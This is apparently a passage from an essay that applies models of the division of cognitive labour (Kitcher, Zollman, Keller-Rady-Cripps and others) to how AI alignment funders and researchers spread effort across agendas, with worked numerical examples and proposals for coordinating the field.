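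In Kitcher's simpler version, n people working on a method succeed with probability

p × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the method's promise and k measures how quickly extra people help. The running example has the same form, with e^(−k) equal to 0.8. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. With N people in all, the best number to put on method 1 is then

N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂) / 2k.

The community should start from an even split and shift a few people towards the favourite agenda. The number to shift doesn't depend on the community's size, so a large community should be closer to an even split than a small one.

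Kitcher then replaced the high-minded chemists with selfish ones who want a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning. Agendas A and C from the earlier example fit this model, because C is sound exactly when A is not. With ten teams on A, each has a 5.4% chance of the prize. A team that moved to C would have an 8% chance, so one moves. The moves stop with seven teams on A and three on C, which gives the community a 66.9% chance of success. The best division, six on A and four on C, would raise this to 67.9%.

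Self-interest fails to spread teams across agendas if an agenda needs a critical mass. Suppose that five teams can realise an agenda's full promise, but one team alone achieves only about a tenth of it, as on Kitcher's second curve. A lone team on C would have a 4.2% chance of the prize, less than the 6% it has as one of ten on A. No team would therefore move alone, although two moving together would each have a 7% chance. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group. In alignment, a funder who pays for several teams at once could do the same.

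*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) uses similar reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. This rule draws people away from crowded projects, and Strevens thinks it works especially well when a second success adds little. The running example fits this condition, but a second success is essential when safety needs both agendas. *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero, 2017) adds that credit for being first systematically discourages replication. Replication matters in interpretability because a plausible explanation of a model can turn out not to match anything in it.

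Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon object that both models assume scientists know too much, including where everyone else is working and how likely each project is to succeed, as Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* recounts. Lacking even part of this knowledge can matter a lot. The ten funders above agree completely about the odds but still do badly because each has to guess what the others will do.

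### When a shared result ends the debate too soon

Kitcher's chemists know from the start how promising each method is, but the researchers in a 2010 model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman have to find out. They choose between two treatments, one slightly better than the other. In each round, they all use the treatment they currently prefer on a batch of patients, then revise their opinions based on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.

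Zollman found that communities in which everyone hears from everyone reach agreement faster but are more often wrong. If the better treatment happens to produce a run of bad results, the whole community sees them at once. If everyone then gives it up, nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. When each researcher hears from only two others, some are likely to miss the misleading results and keep testing the better treatment.

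Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, because it used a stain that doesn't show them well. Most researchers ignored the bacterial explanation of ulcers for the next two decades, and it later proved correct. But the theory may already have been in decline before the study, in which case the study did less harm than it seems.

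Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with a wider range of assumptions. Limiting communication helped only when the community was small, the batches of data were small and the treatments were nearly equal. With ten researchers and batches of 1,000, the benefit disappeared once the better treatment worked 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the other. With 100 researchers and treatments only a tenth of a percentage point apart, the fully connected community was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the sparsely connected one was always right but took 1,977 rounds.

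Parts of alignment research look like the difficult cases. Some agendas have a handful of people, and a year without a breakthrough is weak evidence about whether an agenda is sound. But withholding results would be a poor response, particularly if AI is advancing too quickly for the field to spend a hundred times as long deciding. Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have researchers see all the data but keep testing both options, whether from stubbornness or a wish to explore, and require more evidence before treating a question as settled. Researchers can be too stubborn, though. When Zollman combined very strong initial opinions with limited communication, the simulated researchers often still disagreed when the simulation ended.

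Switching costs can help the field by keeping teams on an agenda for longer. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* includes behavioural inertia among the things that help a group by preserving several solutions for longer. If agenda B overtakes agenda A, a team that stays on A because retraining would take a year continues to produce evidence about A. That team's funder bears the cost of switching, but other funders learn something from the delay.

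### Waiting for somebody else to run the experiment

The researchers in Zollman's model choose experiments without considering what they might learn from them. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004; final version 2005), the players do take this into account, and each hopes the others will run the experiments.

Each player divides time between safe work, which yields s a year, and a risky option. If the risky option is good, it succeeds at random moments, λ times a year on average, and yields g a year on average, which is more than s. If it is bad, it never succeeds. It is good for everybody or for nobody, and everyone sees everyone's results. As long as nobody succeeds, they all become more pessimistic. A group of N players who shared their gains equally should give up when the chance that the option is good falls to

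p* = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs), where μ = r/λ

and r is the discount rate. A larger group should persist longer, because a success benefits more players.

Self-interested players who all behave alike stop working on B when their belief that it is sound falls to the level at which a single player would stop, however many of them there are. Suppose that safe work yields 1 a year and a sound B yields 2, with one success every five team-years on average. The discount rate is 10%, and everyone initially gives B a 50% chance of being sound.

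| Who decides | Gives up B at | Team-years spent on B by then | Chance of abandoning a sound B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | 25% | 5.5 | 33% |
| Five funders, each for itself | 25% | 5.5 | 33% |
| Five funders acting together | 8.3% | 12.0 | 9% |

The five selfish funders stop too early because each bears the full cost of its own work on B while all five benefit from a success. Just before the point where the group should stop, another experiment is worth only a fifth of its cost to the funder who pays for it. Keller and colleagues found that if the players take turns in ever smaller steps, so that nobody is the last to contribute, they can do almost as much experimenting as the ideal group, though more slowly.

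The result depends partly on the assumption that one success proves the option good, after which a player learns nothing useful from anyone else's experiments. In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010), where even the worse kind of risky option can succeed, having other players encourages some experimentation beyond the point where a single player would stop. Results in alignment are seldom conclusive, so the problem is probably milder there than in the table.

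It also depends on what the players want. A philanthropist who only wants to prevent a catastrophe gains just as much from somebody else's breakthrough, and so has no reason to hold back. One who wants successes to show to donors has some reason to, and a company has more, because its researchers could be improving a product. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) studied a version in which the safe option is worth more to one player than to the other. In the equilibrium they describe, the player with the better safe option experiments less. They offer this as a reason why innovations often come from start-ups. By the same reasoning, the most profitable AI companies would leave the riskiest agendas to outsiders.

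### Can a company leave an agenda to its competitors?

A company that specialises relies on others to share what they find. Suppose that one company puts five team-years into A and another puts five into B. If they share any breakthrough, both have a safety method 60.4% of the time. If they keep their results secret, both have one only 13.6% of the time, which matters because an accident at either could harm everybody. Under secrecy, they would do better if both worked on A, because both would then have a method 27.1% of the time.

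Leo Gao continued with ambitious interpretability at OpenAI, while Google DeepMind gave it up. These complementary choices therefore protect the two companies only if each publishes what it learns. Companies do publish a good deal, but a commenter on the online post *PSA* regretted that people who make commercial models more honest learn lessons about oversight that they don't publish.

Companies may also all prefer the same agendas. Nate Soares of MIRI argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that most research that helps people direct AI systems probably also makes those systems more capable. If so, a company can justify such research on commercial grounds, but it lacks that justification for work on a theory of safety for machines that don't exist yet. Every company has the same incentive, so adding another to the field may add little variety.

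### Do alignment researchers follow the crowd?

A dominant funder can make the field uniform if others copy it. In the running example, a large funder might control seven of the ten team-years, roughly Coefficient Giving's share of philanthropic funding in 2025. If it put all seven into A and the smaller funders all chose B, the field would still have a 60.2% chance of success. If the smaller funders also chose A, the chance would fall to 53.6%. The risk of uniformity is greater if applicants write their proposals to suit the large funder, because the smaller funders may then receive no other kind.

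Researchers also go where the jobs are, and some grant systems reinforce this. Ottaviani's *Resource Allocation across Fields* (2019) contrasts the US National Science Foundation, which sets a budget for each field in advance, with the European Research Council, which divides its money in proportion to applications. An alignment funder using the European method would give the most money to the agendas that already had the most trained people, and those agendas would then train most of the next applicants.

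*PSA* makes the clearest complaint about crowding. It warns that almost nobody is working directly on aligning superintelligent AI, and lists as exceptions only the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a newly announced group, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. A long reply put the number at a few hundred, counting people who study how models generalise or how to supervise them. But it agreed that incremental improvements had attracted much more investment than methods meant to work at any level of ability, and argued that many people were underrating such methods.

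That doesn't prove herding, because people may converge on an agenda for good reasons. The same commenter pointed out that incremental work looks more exciting as AI improves, since the problems of current models come to resemble the long-run problems people worry about. An earlier essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, made nearly the opposite complaint. It estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and said many of them did abstract theory with little connection to real models. The field has since moved in the direction the essay called for, which could be a response to evidence or a change of fashion.

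In the experiment by Baig and colleagues, experienced researchers barely agreed on which safety proposals were better. If people with such different opinions chose their work freely, they should spread out across agendas without any help. The concentration in a few agendas would then have more to do with jobs, mentors and funding than with a shared judgement. But these proposals all addressed the same question, and researchers may agree more about whole agendas.

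### Researchers who each start their own agenda

Some theorists worry about fragmentation instead. The theorist who observed that talented newcomers tend to start new directions tried several times to get leading researchers to work on the same agenda, and failed. He thinks this is because the subject allows so many directions and few people share the intuitions needed to follow any one of them. Others blame the culture of online forums, where reinventing an idea in your own terms is more fun and earns more approval than building on someone else's. A university researcher who reinvented ideas this way would struggle to publish.

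Both complaints can be true, since the crowding is mostly in experimental work and the scattering mostly in theory. Whether the scattering does harm depends on how good the new agendas are. Ten teams that each spent a year on their own independent agenda would match the best division between A and B only if every new agenda had about a 45% chance of being sound. At 10%, they would succeed 18% of the time. If an agenda also needs several people to produce anything, all ten could fail even if every idea was sound. A theorist deciding whether to start something new should therefore consider joining an existing agenda that is short of people. This would also make the field more varied than joining the favourite would.

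### What could coordinate the field?

Dasgupta and Maskin noted in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) that governments can change the number of parallel research efforts by spending public money or by changing the rewards, such as the length of patents. Alignment funders have similar tools, and the cheapest is to publish their plans. Unless Coefficient Giving publishes its totals for each agenda, a small funder can't easily tell whether agenda A already has nine team-years or three. Announcing plans in advance would be more useful, provided that other funders wait to see them before deciding. If all funders publish on the same day and react the next, they may all rush to fund the same neglected agenda.

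According to *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, selfish players who can see all of each other's results stop experimenting as early as a single player would, even if a mediator helps them coordinate. When results are private and players can send only simple messages, they can sometimes reach the best outcome for the group. This is a weak argument for secrecy in alignment, because many funders want the same thing and hearing about a failed experiment can save another team a year. It would be better to publish everything and agree beforehand that at least one team will continue after a discouraging result.

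Funders with different criteria would reduce the damage from one organisation's mistakes. Having more funders isn't enough if they all consult the same advisers. A dominant funder could give part of its budget to people who disagree with it and let them decide alone, much as Manifund does on a small scale. It would have to accept grants it considers mistakes, because otherwise its own criteria would still determine what gets funded.

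Krakovna has suggested a lottery among good proposals, which sacrifices little quality when experts can barely agree on which is better. Judging by the table of ten funders, it could also achieve most of what coordination would. But if 90% of the acceptable proposals concern agenda A, then on average 90% of the winners will too. A funder who wants variety would have to exclude agendas that are very unlikely to work, draw one of the remaining agendas at random, and then draw a proposal within it.

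Longer grants most directly address the problem of stopping too early. In the five-funder example, an agreement to pay for 12 team-years on B rather than 5.5 would cut the chance of abandoning a sound agenda from 33% to 9%. It would also spend another 6.5 team-years on B whenever B was unsound, so it makes sense for only a few agendas. The funders should also stagger the end dates. If every grant expired in the same month, they would again all be choosing at once, with the same new evidence.
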